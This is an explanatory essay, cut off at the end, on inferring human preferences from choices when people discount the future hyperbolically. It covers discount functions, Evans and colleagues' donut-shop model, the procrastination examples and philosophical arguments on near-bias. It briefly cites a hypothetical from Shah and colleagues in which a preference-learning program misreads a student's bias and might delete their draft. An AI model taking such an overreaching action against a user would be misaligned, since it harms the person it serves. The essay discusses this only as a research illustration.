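# Inferring preferences from hyperbolic discounters: is impatience an error or part of what a person wants?

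## Discounting, near-bias and learning preferences from choices

A person smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A computer system must infer what this person values from a record of their choices, perhaps to recommend products or act as an assistant. Judging by the purchases alone, the person values cigarettes a great deal, but the regret suggests that the purchases are a poor guide. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this smoker in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to point out that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still get that person's values wrong.

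Preference inference, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, means working back from choices to the values that produced them. The smoker is a hard case because of impatience, the tendency to choose sooner rewards over larger later ones. Impatience might be part of what a person wants, as a taste for salt is, or it might get in the way of what they want. A system that learns from choices has to assume one or the other, and the two assumptions lead to different conclusions about what the smoker wants.

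### Discount functions

A discount function gives the weight a person puts on a reward at each delay. A reward's value to the person now is its size times its weight, and a plan's value is the sum of its rewards' values.

Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay d a weight of γ^d, with γ between 0 and 1, so the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each extra day. Hyperbolic discounting gives it a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets the steepness, so the weight shrinks by a larger proportion at first than later. With k = 1 and delays in days, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward's value, while waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by about 3 per cent.

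Economists often use a simpler form, the beta-delta function, which gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period t a weight of βδ^t. The term δ is an ordinary discount factor per period, and β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not happening now. Economists call this extra weight on the immediate moment present bias. When β is 1, the function is exponential discounting. *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey by the economists Ericson and Laibson (2018), reports that most estimates put δ near 1 and β clearly below 1. Estimates of β vary. It is roughly 0.5 in one model of lifetime consumption, while one laboratory study found 0.89 for effort but 0.97 for money.

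A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 who is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/2, or $55, today. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/31, about $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, the same person takes the $100. The preference switches when the smaller payment is nine days away, at which point each option is worth $10.

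This is time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new. Exponential discounters don't do this. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, explains that the weight at delay t + n divided by the weight at delay t is γ^n for every t, so a one-day delay reduces value by the same proportion next month as it does tonight. Someone with a daily γ of 0.95 waits for the $110 in both cases, while someone with 0.9 takes the $100 in both. A beta-delta discounter with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 switches. They take $100 now because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $99 to them, but a month ahead they prefer the $110 because β reduces both payments equally.

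The theory is about when people feel pleasure and pain, and choices about money measure this only indirectly. People can save money or borrow against it, so someone who takes $100 today may not enjoy it today. Food is a better test. In a 1998 experiment that Ericson and Laibson describe, Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among those who both chose and received the snack after lunch, 26 per cent chose an unhealthy one in advance, and 70 per cent did when the experimenters let them choose again on the day.

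### The gym membership

The discount function alone does not determine what an impatient person will do. Skalse and Abate (2025) show this with an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, they can exercise or go home, and after exercising they enjoy the benefits. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the weights for now, one step ahead and two steps ahead are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

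| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 |
| Seen from the start | −1 | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| Seen from the gym door | already paid | −16 | 15 | −1 |

Viewed from the start, the full plan is worth 1, which is better than going home. At the gym door, the effort is immediate and counts in full, but the benefits have risen only from 10 to 15, so going home looks better.

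A naive person does not foresee this. They buy the membership because the full plan looks good, then go home at the door and end up with −1, the worst available result. A sophisticated person works backwards. They know they would turn round at the door and end up with −1, so they stay at home and get 0. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, even though the plan no longer looks worthwhile at the door. Economists also allow for mixtures, such as people who know that temptation is coming but underestimate its strength.

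Skalse and Abate prove that these distinctions disappear under exponential discounting. This happens in the gym example because the plan's value at the start is −1 plus γ times its value at the door, so a plan worth starting must also be worth finishing.

The three people in this example have the same discount function and the same reward function (how much they value each outcome before any discounting), but they behave differently, which makes their preferences hard for an onlooker to infer. The sophisticated one avoids the gym entirely and looks just like somebody with no interest in fitness. The resolute one looks like a patient exponential discounter. Only the naive one, who pays for a membership and never goes, shows any sign of conflict, and an onlooker could attribute that to a change of circumstances. Skalse and Abate do not try to decide which type fits real people best.

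### Four things that look like impatience

A discount curve fitted to someone's choices does not explain why they made them. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, the philosopher Greene imagines a researcher who offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow. You might take the one because the researcher could be lying, because tomorrow's cookies could be stale, or because you get to eat it sooner, and the researcher couldn't tell which from your choice alone.

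Doubt about whether the reward will come is the easiest of these grounds to defend. You will almost certainly enjoy dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight, but if you take a voucher for next year, the restaurant may close or you may stop liking it before you go. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, treats it as uncontroversial that preferring the sooner dinner for this reason is rational. Doubt can even produce hyperbolic discounting. Sozou (1998) showed that if a promise has a constant but unknown rate of falling through, and your uncertainty about that rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the promise survives to delay t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). But this kind of doubt does not make you change your plan. If the promise has held for thirty days, that is evidence that the rate is low, so on the thirtieth day you keep waiting for the $110, as you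 intended.

A person may also care about next month as much as today but miscalculate the value of future rewards. In a model by Gabaix and Laibson, people's forecasts of future rewards are noisy. Because people know their forecasts are unreliable, they rely on their general expectations and give the particulars of the future less weight than they should. In other models, people discount at a constant rate over time as they perceive it, but the gap between day 30 and day 31 feels shorter than the gap between today and tomorrow. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion. Someone who discovers the error will try to correct it, and has no particular reason to restrict their own future choices.

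Exponential discounting with a low γ is a steady preference for sooner rewards. The preference can be very strong, but it involves no mistake about the facts and no change of mind. Greene distinguishes an exponential discounter from a hyperbolic one using a case where neither exercises in the morning. The exponential discounter never sets the alarm, whereas the hyperbolic discounter sets it and then ignores it.

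People ignore the alarm because of the special pull of the present, which the beta-delta function represents with β. Some economists prefer to model this pull as temptation, where having the biscuit within reach makes refusing it unpleasant. A person might then pay to keep biscuits out of the house even though they would have resisted them, and their preferences can be consistent over time once the unpleasantness of resisting is included. Ericson and Laibson group the present-bias and temptation models, along with several others, under the name "present focus". They avoid "bias" for the whole family because calling the behaviour a bias presupposes that it is a mistake.

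The smoker may doubt they will live long enough to benefit from quitting, or may underestimate the harm. Or they may have always cared much more about this year than about old age. Their regret makes that last explanation less likely, since a steady discounter who knows the risks should still think the cigarette was worth smoking at the time. Regret fits better with the pull of immediate rewards, or with a miscalculation the person later discovers.

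Philosophers use the term near-bias for caring more about a good or bad experience because it is closer in the future, apart from any difference in its size or probability. Preferring a sooner reward because the later one is in doubt is therefore not near-bias, and neither is miscalculating. A steady preference for sooner rewards usually is near-bias, and so is an extra preference for immediate ones when nearness itself explains it. Most real choices will have a mixture of these causes. Greene argues convincingly that the philosophical dispute remains, because if nearness is a bad reason for a preference, adding a good reason such as probability does not make nearness a good one. The mixture is a bigger problem for a system that learns from choices, because it has to estimate how much of the observed impatience comes from each cause before it can treat them differently.

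### Inferring values from choices

To infer preferences, a researcher predicts how someone with a candidate reward function would behave and compares the prediction with what the person did. Candidates that make the observed behaviour likely become more credible, and the rest become less so. The prediction requires a theory of how people get from values to actions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that many different pairings of a reward function with a way of planning would produce the same behaviour.

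The usual theory is that people choose the best option, apart from random error. In its common mathematical form, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αV), where V is the action's total value, including its future effects, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 1 and a smoker smokes on 99 evenings out of 100, smoking must be worth ln 99, or about 4.6 units, more to them than abstaining. The one evening without a cigarette counts as the error under this model, though the smoker may be proud of it.

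Economists arrived at the same formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that in economic models the randomness represents passing circumstances that the person can see but the observer cannot. They also note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known in advance. In the largest published application of this approach they know of, researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

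Random errors tend to average out as observations accumulate, but the pull of immediate rewards shifts choices in the same direction every time. If this pull is a distortion of what the person wants, more observations will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer. A model with a single exponential discount factor also cannot account for someone who plans to quit tomorrow and then does not, except by treating the reversal as noise.

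Better theories of planning can improve predictions of what people do. Kim and colleagues dropped the standard assumption that people look ahead over the whole future, and let the depth of foresight vary with the situation. In a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55 to 65 per cent. But the reward function their method recovered was consistent with the one from the standard method, so predicting people better doesn't necessarily reveal anything new about their values. Evans and colleagues address values directly by building hyperbolic discounting into the model of the person and inferring its strength along with the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites their paper as an example of how learning a person's suboptimality can improve reward inference. Calling the discounting suboptimal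 assumes that it isn't part of the person's values, which modelling has not shown.

### Debunking near-bias

One way to argue that near-bias is an error is to debunk it by showing that people care more about nearer experiences because of a cause unrelated to whether nearness matters. For example, Greene suggests that sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rule of thumb for judging probability. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that a successful debunking can remove a person's justification for believing that nearness matters, but cannot show that the belief is false. Derek Parfit thought it did less than that. In the passage Kahane discusses, Parfit calls an attitude's evolutionary explanation "neutral", except that it stops anyone from citing the attitude's popularity as evidence in its favour.

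If the debunking argument succeeds, it is still unclear what a preference learner should do. Suppose a system has learned every number in the gym example and must advise the member, who is standing at the door. Going in is worth 14 without discounting, 2 by the weights the member held when buying the membership, and −1 by the weights the member holds now. The debunking argument counts against both the 2 and the −1, since both are calculated by giving experiences less weight for being further off. But the member is about to act on the −1, and the system's job was to learn what the member wants.

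## How a program can infer preferences from a hyperbolic discounter

Unlike the gym example, which supplied every number, a real system starts with only a record of what somebody did. It has to estimate how much they value each outcome, how steeply they discount and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that estimates all three together from short sequences of actions. The preferences it infers also depend on a choice its designers made before giving it any data.

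### From values to actions

Evans and colleagues start with someone who does not discount at all. In state s, which might be a street corner, this person takes action a with probability

C(a; s) ∝ e^(α·EU(s, a))

This is the rule from the smoking example, with the action's expected utility, EU, in the exponent and α again setting how reliably the person picks the best action. An action's expected utility is its own utility plus the expected utility of whatever the person does next:

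EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, a′ is the action the person expects to take there, and E is an average over the possibilities. EU appears on both sides of the equation, so calculating the value of the first step of a walk requires predicting all the later steps.

Discounting enters through a delay d, which counts the steps between now and the action the person is thinking about:

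EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

Each step into the imagined future raises the delay d by one and reduces the weight on outcomes at that step. When the person actually acts, d is 0. The utility function U is the same at every delay.

The formula still needs a forecast of the next action, a′, and naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they make it. The naive person uses C(s′, d + 1), with the delay set to d + 1, because they assume they will weigh the options then as they do now. The sophisticated person uses C(s′, 0), because the delay will be 0 when they make that choice. Both still discount the outcomes by their delay from today.

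Evans and colleagues also account for things a person may not know, such as which restaurants are open. Their full model gives the person a probability distribution p(s) over possible states of the world. The person updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation and averages expected utility over the states they still think possible.

### A donut shop on the way to a cafe

The program's test cases are walks to lunch on a small street map. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which allows for food that is tempting now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut gives 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a vegetarian cafe gives 2 and then 12. The donut shop is three steps from the start and the cafe is five, by a route that passes the shop. With k = 1, the two meals have these values:

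| | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | 6 | 14 |
| From the start | 1.70 | 2.05 |
| After one step | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| After two steps, next to the shop | 3.67 | 2.90 |

For example, at the start the donut is worth 10/4 − 4/5 = 1.7 and the cafe is worth 2/6 + 12/7 ≈ 2.05. After one step, the cafe is still narrowly ahead. After two, the donut's payoff of 10 is only one step away, and the donut is worth more than the cafe.

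When a naive person at the start imagines standing next to the shop, they still count the delays from the start. They compare 1.70 with 2.05, predict that they will walk on, and set out for the cafe. Two steps later they go in and buy a donut.

A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero in the forecast, finds that the donut would win by 3.67 to 2.90, and concludes that the short route ends in the donut shop, which makes that route worth 1.70 to them. A longer route of six steps avoids the shop and is worth 2/7 + 12/8, or 1.79, so they take it. Foresight doesn't always lead to the better meal, because if the detour took seven steps, it would be worth only 1.58 and the sophisticated person would knowingly head for the donut.

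### Working back from the path

The program receives the path and has to recover the person. A candidate person consists of beliefs p(s), a utility function U, a discount constant k, a noise level α and a type Y, which is either non-discounting, naive or sophisticated. Writing θ for the whole bundle, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that such a person would walk the observed path, calculated from the model above. The second is the prior. Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous quantities into a grid, and calculated the joint posterior, which is a probability for each complete combination of beliefs, utilities, type, k and noise. Separate estimates would not show that a change in one component can compensate for a change in another.

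When a walker's path ends at the donut shop, the program infers from the posterior that the walker is either naive or very erratic. A simple desire for a donut is a less likely explanation because the map contains a second, identical donut shop slightly nearer to the start in another direction, and anyone who simply wanted a donut would have gone there. (In the worked example, a second shop 2.9 steps away would be worth 1.75 at the start, too little to change either person's route.)

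The worked example lets us compare these explanations. A person who doesn't discount prefers the cafe by 8 units when next to the shop, and with α = 1 would go in for a donut about once in 3,000 times. The naive discounter with the same α does so 68 per cent of the time. Lowering α to 0.1 makes choices more random and raises the non-discounter's rate to 31 per cent, but someone that erratic would probably not have walked directly to the corner.

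If the walker is naive, the path sets both a lower and an upper limit on the cafe's value. With the other numbers fixed and no noise, the cafe's delayed utility, previously set to 12, must be more than about 9.9, or the walker would have chosen the nearer donut shop at the start. It must also be less than about 15.8, or the walker would have gone past the second shop. So the cafe is the better meal overall, but only by a moderate margin.

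The detour is even more informative because it limits x on both sides. The value of x must be above about 11.7, or the extra steps would not be worth taking, and again below 15.8, because someone who valued the cafe more than that could use the short route without giving in. These limits depend on k. With k at 0.5 and the original utilities, the cafe is worth more than the donut even beside the shop (4.80 against 4.67), so the detour would be pointless. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in their posterior, where the detour is most probable when the cafe's utility and the discount constant are in balance.

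The walker may also have taken the detour for a reason unrelated to temptation. A noodle shop stands on the longer route, and in one version of the example it is closed. The walker may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. The path is good evidence that the walker likes noodles if they were confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they thought it was closed.

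### Two donuts and one vegetarian lunch

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three lunches by the same person, who ate donuts twice and took the long detour to the cafe once. The program put the probability that this person prefers the cafe at 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.54 to 0.64, even though counting choices would favour donuts. A sophisticated discounter who prefers the cafe may still eat donuts when the shop is hard to avoid, but someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk around a donut shop. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as an error, which also makes its predictions of later lunches vague.

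If the prior treats the two restaurants alike, observing three lunches raises the probability only a little, from 0.5 to 0.59, because the person could still plausibly be an erratic donut-lover. Evans and colleagues report that the probability rises as the prior gives less weight to high noise.

To check whether such inferences are reasonable, they asked people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the walk that ends in a donut or the detour. Participants had evidence from two earlier lunches that the walker liked the cafe, and they knew that the walker was well informed about the restaurants. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for the donut walk, and avoiding temptation was rated highest for the detour. Wanting variety, liking long walks and simply liking donuts all scored lower. But participants didn't have to think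 of temptation themselves, because it was on the list, and the earlier lunches were already evidence against the main alternative, that the walker simply liked donuts.

In the second experiment, people saw a single walk, knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge, and wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one people explained the donut walk and 40 explained the detour. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and their top three explanations were the same as the program's. As the worked example shows, temptation ranks lower because it fits the path only if the cafe's value falls within a narrow range, while a walker who doesn't know about the nearer donut shop would take the same path under many different utilities.

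In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. The cafe got 54 per cent of the answers, which Evans and colleagues compare with the 59 per cent probability the program gave it. They report a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the interval should be nearly twice as wide. The two figures also measure different things, since if all 50 people had thought there was a 59 per cent chance that the walker preferred the cafe, they would all have named it. Still, anyone who counted lunches would have named the donut shop, and about half of these people did not. That is decent evidence against the rule that people value most what they choose most often.

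Agreement with human judges can show that a program interprets behaviour roughly as an ordinary observer would. This is useful for an assistant that has to make sense of everyday behaviour, but it does not show that the observer is right. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), a summary of the research project, Kumar reports that the team assumed human judges provide a "gold-standard" for inferences about simple everyday situations. These judges were assessing lines on a map, and there was no real walker who could be asked about lunch. They may also have been influenced by their own views about donuts. Reversing the labels, so that the detour led to the donut shop, would help to separate judgements about planning from judgements about food.

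Testing a program on real people would not settle whether it infers their preferences correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter would first have to find out a person's true values, which requires assumptions about the same biases. They therefore used simulated people, whose utilities the researcher sets in advance. Simulation can show that a program recovers those utilities, but not that a real discounter has undiscounted utilities that deserve to be called their preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work.

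### Nine days of procrastination

The donut example depends on a carefully drawn map. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe a more familiar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, at a one-time cost of 1, or wait at no cost. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to work. An observer knows the cost and wants to infer R.

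A patient and consistent person would never put off the work until the last day and then do it. They should work on the first day if R is larger than the cost, and never if it is smaller. A naive discounter, however, can easily behave this way. Suppose that k = 1, that the reward comes the day after the work, and that the cost of delay is small enough to ignore. Working today is worth −1 + R/2, and working tomorrow, judged from today, is worth −1/2 + R/3. Alice therefore prefers to work tomorrow whenever R is below 3, and she makes the same choice each day until the last. On the last day she can only work or get nothing, so she works if R is above 2. Waiting eight days and then working would mean that she values the result at between two and three times what it costs her.

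Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models. The "Optimal" model allows only random error, while the "Possibly Discounting" model allows Alice to be either a hyperbolic discounter or an optimal planner with random error. Both estimate R jointly with the amount of noise. After six days of waiting, the Optimal model gives a very high probability that R is below 1, meaning that Alice doesn't think the task is worth doing. The Possibly Discounting model never gives that conclusion a high probability. When Alice finally does the work, the Optimal model can explain the whole sequence only if she acts largely at random. Its average estimate of R therefore returns to about where it began, so under this model the nine days of observation provide almost no information about how much she cares.

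The mistaken model would have looked accurate for most of that time, because it predicted that Alice would wait and she did. In a more extreme example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors elsewhere could easily predict fewer days correctly.

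A model that allows for discounting can still infer that a person cares little about a task they put off. In an earlier version of the example, which Evans and colleagues presented in a talk, somebody promises to comment on a friend's paper, then puts it off for the remaining seven days and never does it. The models with and without discounting both infer that helping the friend is worth little to this person. The discounting model's estimate is higher because steep discounting can explain some of the delay, but it is still low because there is no last-day effort to show that the person cared.

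### Extensions up to 2026

Chan and colleagues tested how much an accurate model of the person matters. They simulated people with several kinds of bias, including hyperbolic discounting, and compared the inferences they got by modelling the bias correctly with those they got by treating it as noise. They found that treating a systematic bias as noise could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. With the correct model, most of the biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative about the person's utilities than perfectly rational behaviour was.

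Suppose that a patient person goes straight to the cafe in the worked example. This shows only that x is more than 4, enough to make the cafe's total higher than the donut's 6. The sophisticated discounter's detour shows that x is between 11.7 and 15.8. Differences in utility often change the behavior of people prone to temptation but not of people who plan perfectly. But these bounds depend on the observer knowing k and knowing that the walker is sophisticated. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias, even with its strength slightly wrong, still worked better than assuming random error.

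A program that assumes the wrong kind of bias can infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributes the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting could conclude that the student enjoys them, and might even delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

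Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such guesses by training a neural network to learn how a person plans. Their simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Because behaviour alone could not separate a person's values from their way of planning, they had to assume either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the researcher already knows the person's values in some tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy they lost by replacing exact planning with a neural network's approximation.

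Skalse and Abate list only three earlier papers that consider hyperbolic discounting in preference inference, including the original by Evans and colleagues. They prove limits on what such methods can recover, and they supply a softmax version of the resolute person, whom the 2016 program leaves out. In the donut example, a resolute walker keeps using the weights from the start, 1.70 against 2.05, and walks past the shop. The 2016 program would have to model this walker as patient, or as a discounter who likes the cafe much more than the walker actually does. Modelling resolute people requires keeping track of when they made their plans, since two of them on the same corner may act differently if they set out at different times.

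Other researchers have applied the same method to different biases. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) applies it to people with two competing decision systems. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues infer which objects a driver tends to overlook, using simulated drivers in scenarios from real traffic. Kim and colleagues' model lets the depth of foresight vary with the situation. In a driving game played by 47 people, it raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 63 to 72 per cent. Across the studies by Kim and colleagues, measures based on the inferred depth correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and of acting without thinking. A short planning horizon can look like steep discounting from outside, but it limits what the person considers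 and need not reflect how much they care about the future.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses a related problem in systems that learn from people's ratings of a language model's answers. It adjusts the equivalent of α so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. This is simpler than Evans and colleagues' approach, which keeps the biased choice as evidence and reinterprets it. The mainstream has changed less, and the 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust still describes the shared aim of economics and machine learning as inferring preferences by assuming that people are rational and have one exponential discount factor.

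### Where the discount constant goes

When the program reports that a walker prefers the cafe, it is comparing totals in U, such as 14 against 6. The constant k belongs to the model of how the walker plans, not to U, and so do the noise and the false beliefs. When the walker is beside the donut shop, discounting puts the donut ahead by 3.67 to 2.90, but the program still reports a preference for the cafe.

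A modeller could have described the same walker with the discounting inside the utility function. Let W(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) be the utility of an action at delay d, and write

EU(s, d, a) = W(s, a, d) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

The right-hand side is the same quantity as before, so both versions assign the same probability to every choice, and no observation could favour one over the other. But W includes the extra weight the walker gives to nearby rewards, so the walker prefers the cafe at the start and the donut when beside the shop, and neither preference is a distortion of the other. A single probability of preferring the cafe, like the 0.59, would then make sense only if it came with the distances to the two restaurants.

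A model can keep discounting separate from the utilities without treating it as an error. In the standard models that Rawat and Rust survey, the discount factor sits outside the reward function, but the person is trying to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, so a low discount factor is part of their objective. Evans and colleagues go further and infer the person's preferences from U alone, which leaves out the discounting. Chan and colleagues instead judge discounting by its degree. Their rational person has an exponential discount factor of 0.99 per step, and they count a person with a lower factor as short-sighted.

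A model can also include impatience in ways that change its predictions. Some economists, for example, treat resisting temptation as unpleasant. If a walker doesn't discount but loses 3 units of utility by passing the donut shop, the short route to the cafe is worth 11 and the detour is worth 14. This walker has consistent preferences and takes the detour, but the model can't account for the naive walker who sets out for the cafe and ends up with a donut.

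The discounting might instead come from beliefs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the rewards and infers the discount function. Like Sozou, they interpret the function's weights as doubt about whether the reward will survive. For a walker who starts with k = 1, two steps without a mishap lower the expected risk per step from 1 to 1/3. The donut is then worth 5.10 and the cafe 6.14, so the walker continues to the cafe. Evidence could therefore distinguish doubt from the pull of a nearby reward, at least in a case as simple as this one.

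*What are biases, anyway?*, another Alignment Forum post, argues that what people call biases can be quite different kinds of mathematical object, and that there are many ways to build an agent with preferences and biases. Data can rule out some of these constructions but can't distinguish U with a separate discount from W with the discount inside, because both predict the same behaviour.

One practical reason to use U is that it stays the same from one moment to the next, so a system can carry it over to a new street map. In their talk, Evans and colleagues give this kind of reason for learning utilities, which they call an "enduring cause" of behaviour. W is just as portable, though, if the system also keeps track of delays. Their other reason is that a successful system could help people "overcome biases", which already treats the discounting as something to overcome. Beside the donut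 shop, a system that advises by U tells the walker to keep going, while one that advises by W tells them to go in, even though both have learned the same things about the walker.

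## The case for treating near-bias as an error to correct

The program that reports a preference for the cafe gives a pleasure the same weight whenever it comes. Philosophers call this temporal neutrality, and most who have written about near-bias think it is rationally required. If they are right, the walker who turns into the donut shop is making a mistake, and a system built to serve the walker should not count the discounting as part of what the walker values.

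### Equal concern for every part of a life

The classic statement comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". John Rawls rejected Sidgwick's utilitarianism but accepted this principle. According to *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, it is a rare point on which leading Kantians and utilitarians agree.

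The words "as such" leave room for many ordinary reasons to prefer one time to another. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains that a temporally neutral person may still prefer the sooner dinner because it is more certain, or spend more on the prime of life if the money will bring more happiness then. They may even want the good years to follow the bad ones, if a life that improves is a better life. In each case the timing affects how much good the person can expect, whereas neutrality only rules out giving weight to the date itself.

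On Brink's view, the member at the gym door should put up with 16 units of effort for a later benefit of 30 because the person who makes the effort also receives the benefit, and so is compensated. Someone who makes a sacrifice for another person may not be compensated, which is why many philosophers who object to harming one person for the sake of others still accept trade-offs within a single life.

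One could object that today's self does the exercise and next year's self enjoys the fitness, so today's self gets nothing back. Brink replies that these selves have no clear boundaries. A momentary self is too brief to act or be compensated, while longer-lasting selves overlap, so each moment belongs to indefinitely many of them and nobody could say which one should receive the benefit. This is a good reason to treat the whole person as the one who gains or loses, but a weaker reason to count every part of the person's life equally, since someone could care about a whole life and still want its goods spread evenly, even if that lowered the total.

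Derek Parfit suggested another ground for discounting. Memories, plans and character connect you more closely to yourself next week than to yourself in thirty years, and it may be reasonable for your concern to weaken as those connections do. Brink rejects this because both selves are equally parts of your life. Even if Parfit is right, his suggestion hardly justifies the walker's discounting. With k = 1, a one-day delay halves a reward's value, but a person's character changes much less than that in a day.

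### Sullivan's two arguments

In *Time Biases* (2018), the philosopher Meghan Sullivan turns this tradition into two explicit arguments, whose premises Timmerman (2020) sets out in *Review of Time Biases*. The Life-Saving Argument starts from the principle that a rational person always prefers their life from now on to go as well as possible. A near-biased person will sometimes choose a smaller good now over a greater one later, even though their life would go better with the greater one. So near-bias is irrational in such cases. In the street map example, the naive walker gets a meal worth 6 when one worth 14 was available.

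Near-biased people can dispute what "as well as possible" means. Beside the donut shop, the walker ranks the remaining options by their discounted values, and the donut comes first. Greene describes a "permissivist" who accepts less pleasure overall to have some of it sooner, and who sees nothing wrong with this. Greene objects that such a person prefers a life that is worse by their own standards. The objection has some force, because how good a life is doesn't seem to depend on today's date, whereas the walker's discounted ranking changes as they walk. But the permissivist can agree that the other life is better and still not want it most.

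Sullivan's Arbitrariness Argument holds that a rational person's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, that distance from the present is an arbitrary difference, and that near-biased preferences respond to it. The argument does not depend on adding up well-being over a life. Its controversial step is the claim that distance is arbitrary. Podgorski describes Garfield, who dislikes pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day, and would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday. Garfield knows exactly how much each would hurt, yet his preference still seems defective. If the day of the week cannot justify choosing more pain, it is hard to see how the number of days from now could.

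One difference is that almost everyone has near-bias, while nobody has Garfield's aversion to Mondays. Someone who defends near-bias on these grounds is relying on how common it is, so it matters why it is common.

The Arbitrariness Argument also challenges a preference that many philosophers want to keep. Suppose a patient wakes in hospital with amnesia and learns that she either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have two hours tomorrow. Most people in her place would hope it was yesterday, even though that means more pain in total. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that anyone who rejects near-bias should reject this preference too. But *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* notes that critics have called the two biases arbitrary in different ways, so perhaps one can be irrational without the other. A preference learner can mostly leave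 the matter open, since no choice it observes or recommends will change how much pain someone had yesterday. Still, the hospital case makes it less obvious that an event's position in time can never matter.

Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides of the time-bias debate, and suggests that people's direct intuitions may be the best evidence available. That makes the origin of those intuitions more important.

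### An evolutionary explanation

Greene calls a debunking account of near-bias the final piece of the case against it. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured discounting because it helped animals to survive and reproduce where delayed rewards were risky.
2. This explanation works equally well whether or not the nearness of an experience affects how good it is for the person who has it.
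3. An attitude deserves no independent weight as a guide to what matters if its cause is unconnected to whether it is justified.
4. So the pull of nearer experiences deserves no independent weight as a guide to a person's good.

Sozou's model of doubtful promises shows how selection could have favoured discounting. Dasgupta and Maskin (2004), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive at any time and eat the lot. If the crows come at a known constant rate λ, the fruit survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and the bird does best to discount exponentially. If the bird doesn't know the rate, it does best to average over the possible rates, which with Sozou's distribution gives the hyperbolic curve:

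∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

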